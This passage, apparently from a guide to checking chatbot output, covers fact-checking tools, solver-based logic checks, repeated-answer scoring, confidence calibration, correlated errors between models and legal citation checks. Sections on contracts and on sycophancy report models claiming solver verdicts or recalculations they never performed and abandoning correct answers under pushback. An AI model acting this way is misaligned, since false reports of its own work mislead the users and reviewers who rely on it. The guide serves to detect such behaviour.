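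ElementCheck correctly labelled only about a quarter of the sentences that the evidence contradicted, whether it used GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.1. A reviewer should therefore treat a "not enough evidence" label as a warning that the claim may be false.

Rephrasing a search helped more than reading further down the results. In a simplified version of ElementCheck, doubling the number of extracts from 10 to 20 lowered the detection rate for unsupported sentences from 16% to 11%. Keeping 10 extracts and adding a second search for the unresolved parts raised the rate from 16% to 52%.

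### Fixed rules and structured records

Where an exact record exists, such as a price list or a database, ordinary code can check a claim without a language model. VerityGate, which Gupta (2026), in *VERITYGATE*, tested on credit card recommendations, works this way. Optimisation software chooses the cards, and a language model explains the choice. For each claim, the model also has to list the records, names and numbers it used. The code then applies four tests, or gates:

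1. Every cited record exists.
2. Every listed name is on the list of permitted names.
3. Every listed number exactly matches a permitted number.
4. The cited record is of the right type, so that a comparison of two cards, for example, cites a record that compares cards.

The software can send failed claims back to the model once with an explanation of the error, and it shows the user only claims that pass. After one retry, 54.3% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's claims passed, and every failed claim broke the fourth rule. A failed claim isn't necessarily false. The third gate rejected "2400.0" because the record had "2400.00", and in a sample of 25 claims, three human raters all accepted four that the code had rejected.

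The raters also unanimously rejected one claim that had passed the gates. Its text mentioned a spending category that was not permitted, but the model had left that category off its list, so the code did not test it. The gates can also miss wrong combinations of permitted items. If a price list has a large crane at £900 a day and a small one at £600, a sentence that swaps the prices would pass because it contains only permitted names and numbers. The gates also cannot find errors in the record itself.

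The code checks a typical explanation with 14 claims in about nine microseconds. Having a language model write the explanation, with one retry, costs between $0.001 for GPT-4o-mini and $0.05 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The rules therefore add almost nothing to the running costs, but these figures exclude the work of writing new rules for each subject.

Fixed rules can also check whether references exist. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) divides this check into six tests: whether the DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication) works, the title exists, the authors match, the journal or conference is right, the entry is complete and different databases agree. In its comparison, checking the DOI alone found only 22% of the false references. GPT-5.1 with access to databases found 97% in May 2026, but also flagged 48% of the genuine ones.

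A combination of a rule-based tool and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better in September 2026. The tool checked every reference and passed only the uncertain ones to Claude. Together they found 99% of the false references and wrongly flagged 3.7% of the genuine ones. These results are probably a best case, because Kim and colleagues developed the tool alongside the test.

False alarms largely determine how much work is left for people. Suppose 20 of 1,000 references are false and each flag takes five minutes to investigate. GPT-5.1 would flag about 490 references, which would take 41 hours to investigate. The combined method would flag about 56, which would take less than five hours.

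### What automated checking costs

In *VEX-Bench* (2026), an AI agent fact-checked articles of machine-written misinformation. Searches, at 2.5 cents each, made up about two thirds of the cost. Qwen3.5-Flash and Grok-4.1-Fast produced articles for about 0.1 cents each, and checking one cost over 20 cents. Applying the same search price to the other systems gives a rough comparison:

| Check | Work covered | Cost |
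|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 107 searches for one answer | $2.67, searches only |
| ElementCheck | 21 searches for one answer | $0.53, searches only |
| EAVer | 3 searches for one answer | $0.08, searches only |
| Agent in *VEX-Bench* | One article from a cheap model | Over $0.20, searches and model use |
| Claim splitting by Jung and colleagues | One medical conclusion, split into claims but not checked | $0.13, model use only |

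The systems handled different texts, so small differences mean little. None of the figures includes human follow-up, which can easily cost more than the software. If an expert needs six minutes per claim, checking a 60-claim answer by hand would take six hours, and following up ten flags would take one.

### When the evidence misleads

If neither a person nor a machine can find a source for a claim, the claim is unconfirmed, but it may still be true. The GPT-5.1 checker in HALLMARK raised so many false alarms partly because it tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match. Records often have gaps, and only 46% of the genuine references in that test had a DOI. A reviewer should try another database and different wording, then ask the supposed author or publisher. If that fails, the reviewer should remove the claim or mark it as unconfirmed. However, the reviewer should treat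 a claim that a roof is safe to walk on as false until someone has inspected the roof.

Several sources may agree only because they copied one another. Newsday and Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*, both quote Rudge on how he spotted the invented book, but both quotes come from a single Associated Press interview. Copying can also introduce errors. The Independent wrote that Deloitte had agreed to "partially refund the government US$290,000", which a reader could easily mistake for the size of the refund. The report cost US$290,000, and the refund was about US$63,000. A checker can confirm the refund from the department's letter demanding repayment, which gives the exact sum.

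A source can also go out of date after someone has checked it. Deloitte corrected its Australian report in September 2025 after a review under its chief risk officer, but the web page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) lists another corrected version, dated 3 February 2026. Anyone quoting an earlier download is quoting text that has since been replaced. Reviewers should record which version they read and when, and check for a newer one before the document goes out.

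Finally, a checker may share the writer's mistake, especially if it relies on its own memory. In the EAVer tests, Claude Opus 4.8 without web search accepted 69% of the unsupported claims in one set and 42% in the other. Search reduces this risk, but the model still chooses the queries and interprets the results. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) used Gemini 4 Argon with Google Search to check factual claims made by four models, and it judged 95.9% of the assessable ones to be supported. Argon had written nearly a third of the pool of claims the researchers sampled, so the figure may be too high. A reviewer who uses an automated checker should therefore follow up its flags and also open the sources behind a random sample of its "supported" verdicts.

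## Checking whether the reasoning holds together

A reviewer can confirm every fact in an answer and still find that the conclusion doesn't follow. Logicians call an argument valid if its conclusion must be true whenever all its premises are true. An argument is sound if it is valid and all its premises are true.

A chatbot might write that every roof built after 1990 can bear a worker's weight, that the factory roof dates from 1995, and that it can therefore bear a worker's weight. The argument is valid, but its first premise is false, so a worker who relies on the argument may fall through the roof.

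A true conclusion can also rest on a bad argument. *VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Charlie, who was born in 2005 and asks in 2023 about a benefit for people under 21. A chatbot that puts his age at 15 or younger still correctly concludes that he qualifies. The same mistake would produce a wrong answer about a benefit that ends at 16.

Forecasts never follow from their premises with certainty. If a crew laid 100 square metres a day on three similar roofs, it will probably do so on the next one, but rain may slow it down. The reviewer therefore has to ask how strongly the premises support the forecast and what could make it wrong.

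### Checking an argument by hand

Suppose the roof plan contains this passage, made up for illustration:

> The crew will bond the new membrane with a gas torch, which is hot work. Hot work requires a permit, and the site manager issues permits on the day. Torching can therefore start at 7 a.m. on Monday.

A reviewer can check it in five steps:

1. Write out the premises and the conclusion as separate sentences.
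2. Add any unstated premises that the conclusion needs.
3. Search the rest of the document for statements that contradict the premises or the conclusion.
4. Look for a counterexample, a situation in which every stated premise is true and the conclusion is false.
5. Change one fact, ask the chatbot again in a new conversation, and see whether the conclusion changes as it should.

The passage's conclusion follows only if the site manager is there by seven and nothing except the permit could delay the work. A Monday when the manager arrives at nine is a counterexample, and one counterexample is enough to show that the argument is invalid. Failing to think of one is only weak evidence that the argument is valid.

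Contradictory statements are often pages apart. For example, a schedule may have the crew removing the old covering until Wednesday, while a later page has them bonding the new membrane on Monday. To find such conflicts, the reviewer can list every date, quantity and condition that appears more than once and compare the versions. This doesn't check the arithmetic, which requires recalculating the figures separately.

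For the last step, the reviewer could replace the torch with a cold adhesive, which should remove the hot-work permit from the plan. If the permit stays, the torch was probably not the real reason for requiring it. Changing the colour of the membrane should make no difference.

Finding unstated premises is the hardest step, even for specialists. In *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026), two people judged whether statements followed strictly from clauses in confidentiality agreements, and they agreed on 81% of the examples. One clause limited the use of information to "the purpose for which it was disclosed". This restricts the recipient to purposes stated in the agreement only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure, a premise that is easy to miss.

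### Asking a model to find the flaws

A language model can check for the same faults, but how many it finds depends on the prompt. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), both people and models found omitted steps harder to detect than contradictions or invented content. A model asked only to check the reasoning found 31% of the omissions, compared with 79% when the prompt listed the types of error. With either prompt, it also flagged 20% of the flawless chains of reasoning. When the prompt focused on omissions, the model found 90% of them but flagged half of the flawless chains.

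The value of the extra detection depends on how common the fault is. If 10 of 100 arguments omit a necessary step, the prompt aimed at omissions would find about one more of them than the prompt that listed error types, but would also raise 27 more false alarms. Checking those false alarms at ten minutes each would take four and a half hours.

Published false-alarm rates may also be too low. *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* (Singh, 2026) reports that a model flagged 16.6% of the correct arguments in a standard test, but 58.9% of correct arguments that followed the same pattern as a fallacy. For example, citing a fire engineer on fire safety resembles the fallacy of citing an authority from an unrelated field. Professional documents often cite experts and precedents legitimately, so the higher rate may be closer to what a reviewer would see.

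Smaller open models have done poorly at identifying fallacies. In *ArgBench* (2026), the highest macro-F1 among Mistral 22B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B was 0.51 on one collection of arguments and 0.13 on election debates.

### How a solver checks an answer

Formal checking replaces the critic's judgement with a calculation done by a solver. *Closing the Loop* (2026) defines a solver as a program that determines whether any set of values makes a logical formula true. In effect, it searches exhaustively for a counterexample.

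Suppose a site has two rules. Hot work requires a permit, and a permit requires a 60-minute fire watch, during which someone stays to look for smouldering material. The chatbot answers that permitted hot work needs no fire watch. The check has four steps:

1. **Translate the rules.** Let H mean that a job is hot work, P that it comes under a permit, and w the required fire watch in minutes. The rules become H → P and P → w = 60, where the arrow means "if … then".
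2. **Translate the answer.** Its premises are H and P, and its conclusion is w = 0.
3. **Search for a case in which the answer is true.** The solver looks for values that fit the rules, the premises and the conclusion together. P forces w to be 60, so w = 0 is impossible and the answer conflicts with the rules.
4. **Search for a case in which the answer is false.** If step 3 finds a case, the solver searches again with the conclusion reversed. If it finds nothing this time, the answer follows from the rules. If it finds a case, the rules leave the matter undetermined.

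| Answer | Can it be true under the rules? | Can it be false? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted hot work needs no fire watch | No | Yes | Conflicts |
| Permitted hot work needs a 60-minute fire watch | Yes | No | Follows |
| Permitted hot work needs two people on fire watch | Yes | Yes | Undetermined |

The third answer may be good advice, but it doesn't follow from these two rules.

A solver can find counterexamples that people and language models overlook. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* describes a park with discounts, credits and a tax. A chatbot tells a senior visitor that $35.40 is not enough to get in. The ordinary senior price is $35.75, but a senior who first buys 15 credits for $9 pays about $35.34 in total. The solver found this case, but Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 accepted the chatbot's answer.

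VeriCoT uses a solver to check each step of a model's reasoning and lists the unstated premises that the step needs. When Feng and colleagues tested it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, a model from 2024, only 15.2% of the answers to tax-law questions passed. Of the answers that passed, 87% reached the right conclusion, compared with 80% of all answers. A reviewer still has to judge the listed premises, because they may be false.

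### A wrong translation produces a wrong verdict

Suppose the model that translated the site rules wrote P → w = 30. The solver would then approve the answer "Permitted hot work needs a 30-minute fire watch", and every step of its logic would be correct. It would still reject the answer that no fire watch is needed, so someone who tested the system with that answer alone would miss the error. Tests should use the exact limits in the rules. Here, 60 minutes should pass and 59 should fail.

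A person who knows the rules should also compare the translation with the original text, preferably by reading a plain-English version of the translation. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) reports a user study of rules governing access to computer systems, in which precise plain-language summaries raised reviewers' accuracy on the hardest task from 39% to 93%.

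Automatic checks catch some errors in the translation but miss others. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett's *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* translates a rule into logic, back into English and into logic again, then tests whether the two logical versions agree. But if the first translation turned 60 minutes into 30, the English version and the second translation would also give 30, so the two logical versions would agree and both be wrong. *FOL-Proof* (2026) instead compares the translation with readings derived from the original sentence, and abstains when the comparison is inconclusive.

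Exceptions are a common source of mistakes. An and colleagues translated an airline's refund policy, which first denies refunds to anyone who didn't take a flight that operated and later lists exceptions. The software treated the first rule as absolute, so it reported a contradiction when a correct answer allowed a refund for a passenger whom the airline had refused to board.

The solver also does not check anything the translation leaves out. Amazon Web Services' *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives the example "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". If the rules have no term for a fake note, the claim may pass.

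### What Amazon's checker catches

Amazon sells this method as Automated Reasoning checks. AWS advertises "up to 99% accuracy" in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). More detailed results appear in a paper by Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) and a later version by An and colleagues, but these figures also come from Amazon's own researchers.

The test used 563 answers to questions about 59 documents. Of the answers, 377 were correct, and the researchers produced most of the other 186 by altering correct ones, for example by removing a condition. They checked each answer three times, using rules that software had translated and nobody had reviewed. Three translations of each answer had to agree before the checker could approve it.

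The paper reports "soundness" of 99.4%, which in this case means that wrong approvals made up 0.6% of all decisions. A checker that approved nothing would score 100%. Ordinary accuracy, the share of correct decisions, was 42.4%. Counting every answer that a checker did not approve as flagged gives this comparison:

| Checker | Wrong answers flagged (detection rate) | Correct answers flagged | Share of flags that were real errors (precision) |
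|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's, three translations must agree | 98% | 85% | 36% |
| Amazon's, one translation | 95% | 72% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking, no solver | 91% | 45% | 50% |
| MiniCheck, a language-model checker | 65% | 16% | 67% |

If 10 of 100 answers were wrong, Amazon's strictest setting would approve about 13 of the correct ones and usually none of the wrong ones. This is useful where a wrong approval would have serious consequences, but a person would still have to check the rest. The errors in the altered answers may also differ from those chatbots really make, as An and colleagues acknowledge.

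Reviewing the translated rules for the airline policy took "several person-hours" and raised the number of correct answers approved from 11 to 20 out of 44. Wrong approvals fell from two to none out of 18, though a sample this small could contain none even if the true rate were as high as 15%. The reviewers had also used about two thirds of the test answers while correcting the rules.

### Tax forms and contracts

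Results in law depend heavily on how precise the text is. In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) had models turn US tax forms and their instructions into programs, then tested the programs on returns prepared by accountants. When GPT-6 calculated 2025 returns directly, it got 38% entirely right, or 66% with web search. The program it wrote from the forms got 95% right on the first attempt and 100% after repairs based on a separate set of returns. Claude Opus 5.5 got 40% right without a program or web search, and between 85% and 95% with a repaired program, depending on the repair method.

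A program can score well on sample returns and still contain wrong rules. The returns used for repairs covered only 44% of the program's branches, which include rules for unusual taxpayers. Han and colleagues compared 50 randomly chosen calculations from Opus 5.5 with a human-written program and found seven differences. Six were the model's errors. The seventh was an error in the human-written program, which gave some widowed taxpayers a $400,000 limit instead of $200,000.

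Contracts proved much harder. Wang and colleagues tested five models on clauses from confidentiality agreements, and the share of examples where the solver's verdict was right ranged from 42% with Llama 3.1 8B to 74.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Always choosing the most common verdict would have scored 48%. Some translations added rules that weren't in the contract, such as obligations that continue after it ends.

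The models also reported verdicts as if they came from the solver when they had not run it. This happened in 15.3% of cases with GPT-OSS-120B and 52.5% with Qwen2.5-72B. Sonnet 4.6's own verdicts were 83% accurate, which was better than the solver's, but a reviewer can't trace them to specific rules. Anyone who needs a formal check should therefore run the solver separately or inspect its log.

### When the set-up pays

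Running the checks costs very little. In an example from AWS's *Amazon Bedrock*, checking 5,000 medical cases a month costs $6.80, or about a seventh of a cent per case. An and colleagues report a delay of 5 to 15 seconds per answer. The main expense is the time experts spend reviewing and testing the rules.

Suppose the set-up takes six hours at $60 an hour, or $360, and checking an answer by hand takes five minutes, or $5. A solver that approves 40% of answers then saves an average of $2 per answer, so the set-up pays for itself after 180 answers. This assumes that users accept approved answers without checking them again. A company that answers thousands of questions about one refund policy would soon recover the cost, while a lawyer reviewing a single contract would not. Each change to the rules also requires another review, so frequent changes can use up the savings.

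Solvers are a poor fit for open-textured standards, whose meaning depends on the circumstances. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* recommends source documents with "clear, unambiguous rules", and a requirement to take "reasonable precautions" against fire is neither clear nor unambiguous. A translator can add a yes-or-no term for "reasonable", but someone must still decide whether the answer is yes. Replacing the word with a fixed number of fire extinguishers would make the rule easy to check but would change the rule. Deciding whether a court case supports a proposition takes the same kind of judgement. In a hot-work procedure with both kinds of rule, the solver can check the 60-minute fire watch, but a fire safety specialist has to assess the precautions.

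## What repeated answers, stated confidence and second models reveal

A solver needs written rules, and a search-based checker needs sources. A user who has neither can still repeat the question, ask the chatbot how sure it is, have it review its answer, or ask a different model. These checks take little effort, but they only compare output with more output, so they can't verify a claim. They can help the user decide which claims to verify first.

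### Scoring ten answers to one question

Suppose a contractor wants to know how long a fire watch the factory's insurer requires after work with a gas torch. The contractor asks a chatbot that has not seen the insurance policy, and repeats the question in ten separate conversations so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. The answers, made up for illustration, are:

| Answer | Times given | Meaning |
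|---|---|---|
| "60 minutes" | 4 | 60 minutes |
| "One hour" | 3 | 60 minutes |
| "30 minutes" | 2 | 30 minutes |
| "Two hours" | 1 | 120 minutes |

The simplest score is the share of answers that match the most common one. It is 40% if the contractor compares wording and 70% if they compare meaning.

The meaning-based approach comes from semantic entropy, a measure that Farquhar and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2024 as a way to detect hallucinations, building on a 2023 paper. A language model groups answers that imply one another, and the software then calculates

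H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. With shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, H is about 1.16 bits. H would be zero if all ten answers meant the same thing and 3.32 if all ten had different meanings. Treating "60 minutes" and "one hour" as different answers would raise H to 1.85 and overstate the disagreement.

Long answers need a different method because no two of them contain the same set of claims. The software takes each claim in one answer and counts how many of the other answers support it. A claim that seven of ten other answers support scores 0.7. A claim that appears in none of them scores zero, even if no answer contradicts it.

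### Why ten identical answers can all be wrong

Agreement measures only how often a model gives an answer, so the most common answer can still be wrong. If the insurer's policy requires two hours, the majority in the example is wrong and the single odd answer is right. The model may give 60 minutes more often because that figure is common in its training text, and asking again doesn't change that text. If a model gives the same wrong answer 99% of the time, the chance that ten answers all repeat it is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%.

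Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 graduate students had collected by putting hard science and mathematics questions to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models 50 times each. On the science questions, the largest model gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and 48% of those answers were wrong. For 28% of the questions, every student who asked got a wrong answer with that level of agreement, although a few of the official answers may be wrong. In a smaller test with 48 science questions, high-agreement answers were wrong 20% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. Agreement rose with accuracy for every model, so it is some evidence that an answer is right, but the same level of agreement came with different error rates in different models.

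Averaging repeated estimates of a quantity, such as a cost, adds even less. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), the errors of repeated estimates from one small model had a correlation of about 0.91. The number of independent estimates that n correlated ones are worth is

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

where r is the correlation. Ten estimates with a correlation of 0.91 are therefore worth about 1.1 independent ones.

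### The 2026 comparison of methods for long answers

In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) compared the main ways of scoring long answers by their agreement with repeated answers to the same request. They used 500 requests for biographies and 400 requests for facts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 4 Maverick each answered every request once and then ten more times for comparison. Gemini 2.5 Flash split the answers into claims and graded them against Wikipedia. GPT-4o regraded a sample, and its grades matched Gemini's on 89–92% of the claims.

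The table gives each method's AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen correct item above a randomly chosen false one. Random guessing would give 0.5. The ranges cover the five models, and the call counts assume an answer with 25 claims in five sentences.

| Method | Extra model calls per answer | AUROC, biographies | AUROC, science and geography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare each claim with the ten other answers | 11 | 0.72–0.79 | 0.67–0.72 |
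| Link all claims to the answers that support them and score how central each claim is | 31 | 0.73–0.80 | 0.66–0.72 |
| Turn each claim into a question and compare six answers to it | 176 | 0.62–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Ask the model how likely each claim is to be correct | 26 | 0.59–0.69 | 0.58–0.65 |
| Compare each sentence with the ten other answers | 10 | 0.65–0.72 | 0.56–0.67 |
| Compare each sentence with the closest sentence in each other answer | 10 | 0.62–0.70 | 0.57–0.67 |
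| Turn each sentence into two questions and compare six answers to each | 65 | 0.65–0.69 | 0.55–0.63 |

Comparing each claim with the other answers gave the best results for the number of calls it needed. The network of claims did slightly better in most tests, but never by more than 0.01, and needed nearly three times as many calls. Five extra answers worked almost as well as ten and reduced the total to six calls. Counting the answers that supported a claim worked better than counting those that did not contradict it.

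The most expensive method did badly because many claims are hard to turn into good questions. For example, "Katherine Ryan was an actor" becomes "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?", but "comedian" is also a correct answer. The model's answers then differ even though the claim is true.

Two of the researchers also checked how well the software had split 15 of the answers into claims. Of the 410 claims it produced, 409 (99.8%) matched the original text and 397 (96.8%) made sense on their own. The software missed three claims. Poor splitting is therefore unlikely to explain the modest AUROC scores.

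The scores are most useful for deciding what to check. When Bouchard and colleagues dropped the lower-scoring half of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, accuracy rose from 72% to about 90%. Out of 100 claims, 28 would be false, about 23 in the lower half and five in the upper half. A reviewer who checked only the lower half would find about 82% of the errors with half the work. Deleting that half instead would also remove about 27 correct claims.

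Few of the methods produced scores that closely matched actual accuracy, so a score of 0.8 does not mean that a claim has an 80% chance of being true. The results may also be worse on obscure subjects, since the science and geography questions covered the topics with the longest Wikipedia articles.

### How well stated confidence matches accuracy

Asking a chatbot how confident it is, as a percentage, takes only one call, but some models give much better percentages than others. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, some of which nobody could answer without having been at a particular place. It used the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.81, while guessing among four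 options and always stating 25% scores 0.1875 on average.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a person with internet access and one minute per question. Five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, although it was newer than several models that did better. The confidence stated by very small models may give no useful signal. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with three to nine billion parameters usually state near-maximum confidence whether they are right or wrong.

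A user can test this by recording the model's stated confidence in each claim that a reviewer later checks. If 12 of 40 claims stated with 90% confidence are false, the model's 90% confidence corresponds to about 70% accuracy for that kind of work.

### Asking the chatbot to review itself

Asking a chatbot to reconsider can correct an error or introduce one. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) replayed conversations with eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with and without a line of user pushback. On arithmetic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed its working in 15% of replies without pushback and, for most of the polite objections, in 70–91% of replies. When it showed its working after an objection, it ended with the correct answer 85–94% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually changed its answer without showing its working, and when the user asserted the opposite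 answer, it abandoned correct answers more often than wrong ones.

How often a model changes its answer also depends on the kind of pushback. On moral questions, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often when the user asserted the opposite view, but only five points more often after a mild challenge that offered no alternative. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13 points after an opposing assertion and 22 after a mild challenge. A model that rarely changes its answer under one kind of pushback may therefore change it more often under the other.

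Other studies conflict on whether a bare "Are you sure?" helps. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that the question made models drop correct answers but did not repair wrong ones. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that it could prompt a correction if the model had room to reason before answering. Self-review is more promising for calculations than for facts, because a model can redo a sum but can't work out a forgotten date. "Recalculate the crane hire from the quantities and show each step" is therefore a better request than "Are you sure?" It is safer to make the request in a new conversation. In some of Huang and Zhang's tests, a faulty derivation already in the conversation made Sonnet 4.6 less likely to abandon the wrong answer.

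A chatbot's explanation may not show how it reached an answer. Huang and Zhang replaced models' reasons for a moral verdict with text of the same length that claimed careful thought but gave no argument. This filler had much of the original text's effect in keeping the verdict from changing under pressure, so the reasons themselves contributed little. Similarly, *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' internal activity contained good information about whether an answer was right, but their stated confidence was almost unrelated to it. This evidence is indirect because neither study traced how a model reached a particular answer. A reviewer should still judge an explanation as an argument, not as a record of what the model did.

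### Asking a different model

If two models give incompatible answers, at least one of them is wrong, so the reviewer knows where to look. Agreement tells the reviewer less. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, both accept 1%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.25, both accept about 3.3%. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested 15 open models and found an average correlation of 0.25 between their text answers. Choosing models from different families did little to reduce shared errors. Reading the models' verdicts from their internal activity lowered the share of false claims that both accepted from 9.8% to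 8.9% with one method and raised it from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

Studies of other tasks also found many shared errors:

- **Wrong answers to multiple-choice questions:** Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on one public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more errors.
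- **Judging what a sentence implies:** Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were worth about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time.
- **Mathematics:** Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 problems to 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, so no vote among them could have produced the right answers.
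- **Forecasts:** In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1–0.3 between human forecasters. By the formula for correlated estimates, the three models' forecasts are worth about 1.2 independent ones.

Newer models may share fewer errors, but the link between accuracy and shared errors in the leaderboard study gives no reason to expect it.

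An inexpensive way to expose some errors that two models share is to ask each model, in separate conversations, whether a claim is true and whether its opposite is true. For example, the claims might be "The policy requires a fire watch of at least 60 minutes" and "The policy requires a fire watch of less than 60 minutes". A model that accepts both has contradicted itself, so its approval of either is not evidence that the claim is true. In tests by Gorbett and colleagues, this method exposed between 30% and 78% of the errors that two models' text answers shared. It misses the rest because a model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one does not contradict itself.

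### When a chatbot reports a check it never made

Self-review can produce a false report. In one of Huang and Zhang's transcripts, Claude Haiku 4.5 had correctly worked through 54 rounds of a calculation. After the user disagreed, it said it would recalculate, but it showed no calculation and gave a new, wrong result. Asking the model whether it really recalculated would only produce another unverified statement.

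The better test is to compare the statement with the tool log, where the software automatically records each file, web page or program the model used. A log the model writes on request is no substitute, because the model can invent that too.

| Chatbot's statement | What the log should contain | What the reviewer still has to check |
|---|---|---|
| "I read the insurance policy" | A request for that file, followed by its text | Whether the text includes the relevant page |
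| "I checked the manufacturer's website" | A request for the page, followed by its contents | Whether the page supports the claim |
| "I ran the calculation" | The program or formula, its inputs and its result | Whether the inputs are right and the answer uses the result |

The log entry should come before the statement and show that the request succeeded. An error message or an empty page means the model had nothing to check. For a web page, the reviewer should search the retrieved text for the words or figures in the answer, since the live page may have changed. If the log contains no entry, the model did not open the file or run the program. It may still have done a simple sum without a tool, so the reviewer has to redo it.

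Many chatbots don't show users a full log. Without one, the user can add an invented reference number to the last page of a test document and ask the chatbot for it. A correct reply shows that the text of that page reached the model, but not that the model used the rest of the document. The user can also send the same request without the attachment. If the chatbot describes the contents anyway, the user should not trust its reports of having read other files. These tests show how a product tends to behave, but the user needs a log to check what it did for a particular answer.

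### Deciding where to look first

A reviewer can use these signals to decide which claims to check first. The first should be those on which repeated answers or different models disagree, those the chatbot gave with low confidence, and reported checks that can't be confirmed from the log. High-stakes claims still need a full check wherever they fall in this order. For example, someone still has to read the policy to verify the fire-watch time, even if the contractor's chatbot gives the same time ten times and a second model gives it too.

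Before skipping checks on less important claims with high scores, a user would need evidence that such claims are rarely wrong, gathered on the same kind of work with the same model and scoring method. To get it, a reviewer would have to check a random sample of high-scoring claims against outside sources. If the reviewer checked about 300 claims from many answers and found no errors, the error rate would likely be below 1%, by the rule of three. The user would need to repeat the test whenever the supplier changed the model.

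## Verifying legal research and drafting

A legal citation contains several claims, any of which can be wrong on its own. In *Miranda v. Arizona*, 384 U.S. 436, 444 (1966), "384 U.S." refers to volume 384 of United States Reports, the series that prints the Supreme Court's decisions. The decision begins on page 436, and 444 is the pinpoint, the page cited for the writer's point. The citation also implies that the decision supports the sentence before it.

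A reviewer should check a citation in this order, because the early checks are quick and a failure can make the later ones unnecessary:

1. **Existence:** Look up the volume, series and first page in a database of court decisions.
2. **Identity:** Compare the names, court and year with the decision that comes up.
3. **Page:** Open the decision at the pinpoint and see whether that page deals with the point.
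4. **Quotation:** Search the decision for the quoted words and compare them exactly.
5. **Support:** Read enough to judge whether the court decided what the draft says it did. The passage may come from a dissenting judge or from a summary of one side's argument.
6. **Current status:** Find out whether a later decision or a new statute has overturned or limited the ruling.
7. **Contrary authority:** Search for decisions that point the other way and that the draft omits.

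In the United States, a free database is usually enough for the first four checks. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes the tools of the Free Law Project, a nonprofit that runs the database CourtListener. CourtListener's Citation Lookup page takes one citation at a time and opens the matching case. Developers can check a whole brief at once against more than 18 million citations. Neither method checks whether the case supports what the draft says.

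Checking whether a case is still good law normally requires a citator, a service that tracks how later courts have treated each decision. Commercial citators require a subscription, and the Free Law Project is still building a free one. Whatever database reviewers use, they need legal training to judge whether a source supports the claim it is cited for and to search for contrary authority.

### One citation from start to finish

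Suppose a chatbot drafts this passage, made up for illustration:

> A court must exclude anything a suspect told police before receiving a warning. *Miranda v. Arizona*, 384 U.S. 436, 444 (1966) ("the prosecution may not use statements … stemming from interrogation of the defendant").

The times below are also illustrative.

| Check | Result | What it takes | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | The decision exists | Free database | 1 |
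| Identity | Names, court and year match | Free database | 1 |
| Page | Page 444 states the rule on warnings | Free copy with page numbers | 3 |
| Quotation | The Court wrote "custodial interrogation", and the draft drops "custodial" | Free database | 2 |
| Support | The ruling covers questioning in custody, and page 478 says volunteered statements remain admissible | Legally trained reader | 20 |
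| Current status | The Court reaffirmed the ruling in *Dickerson v. United States* (2000) | Citator subscription | 8 |
| Contrary authority | *Harris v. New York* (1971) and *New York v. Quarles* (1984) allow some uses of unwarned statements | Lawyer | 25 |

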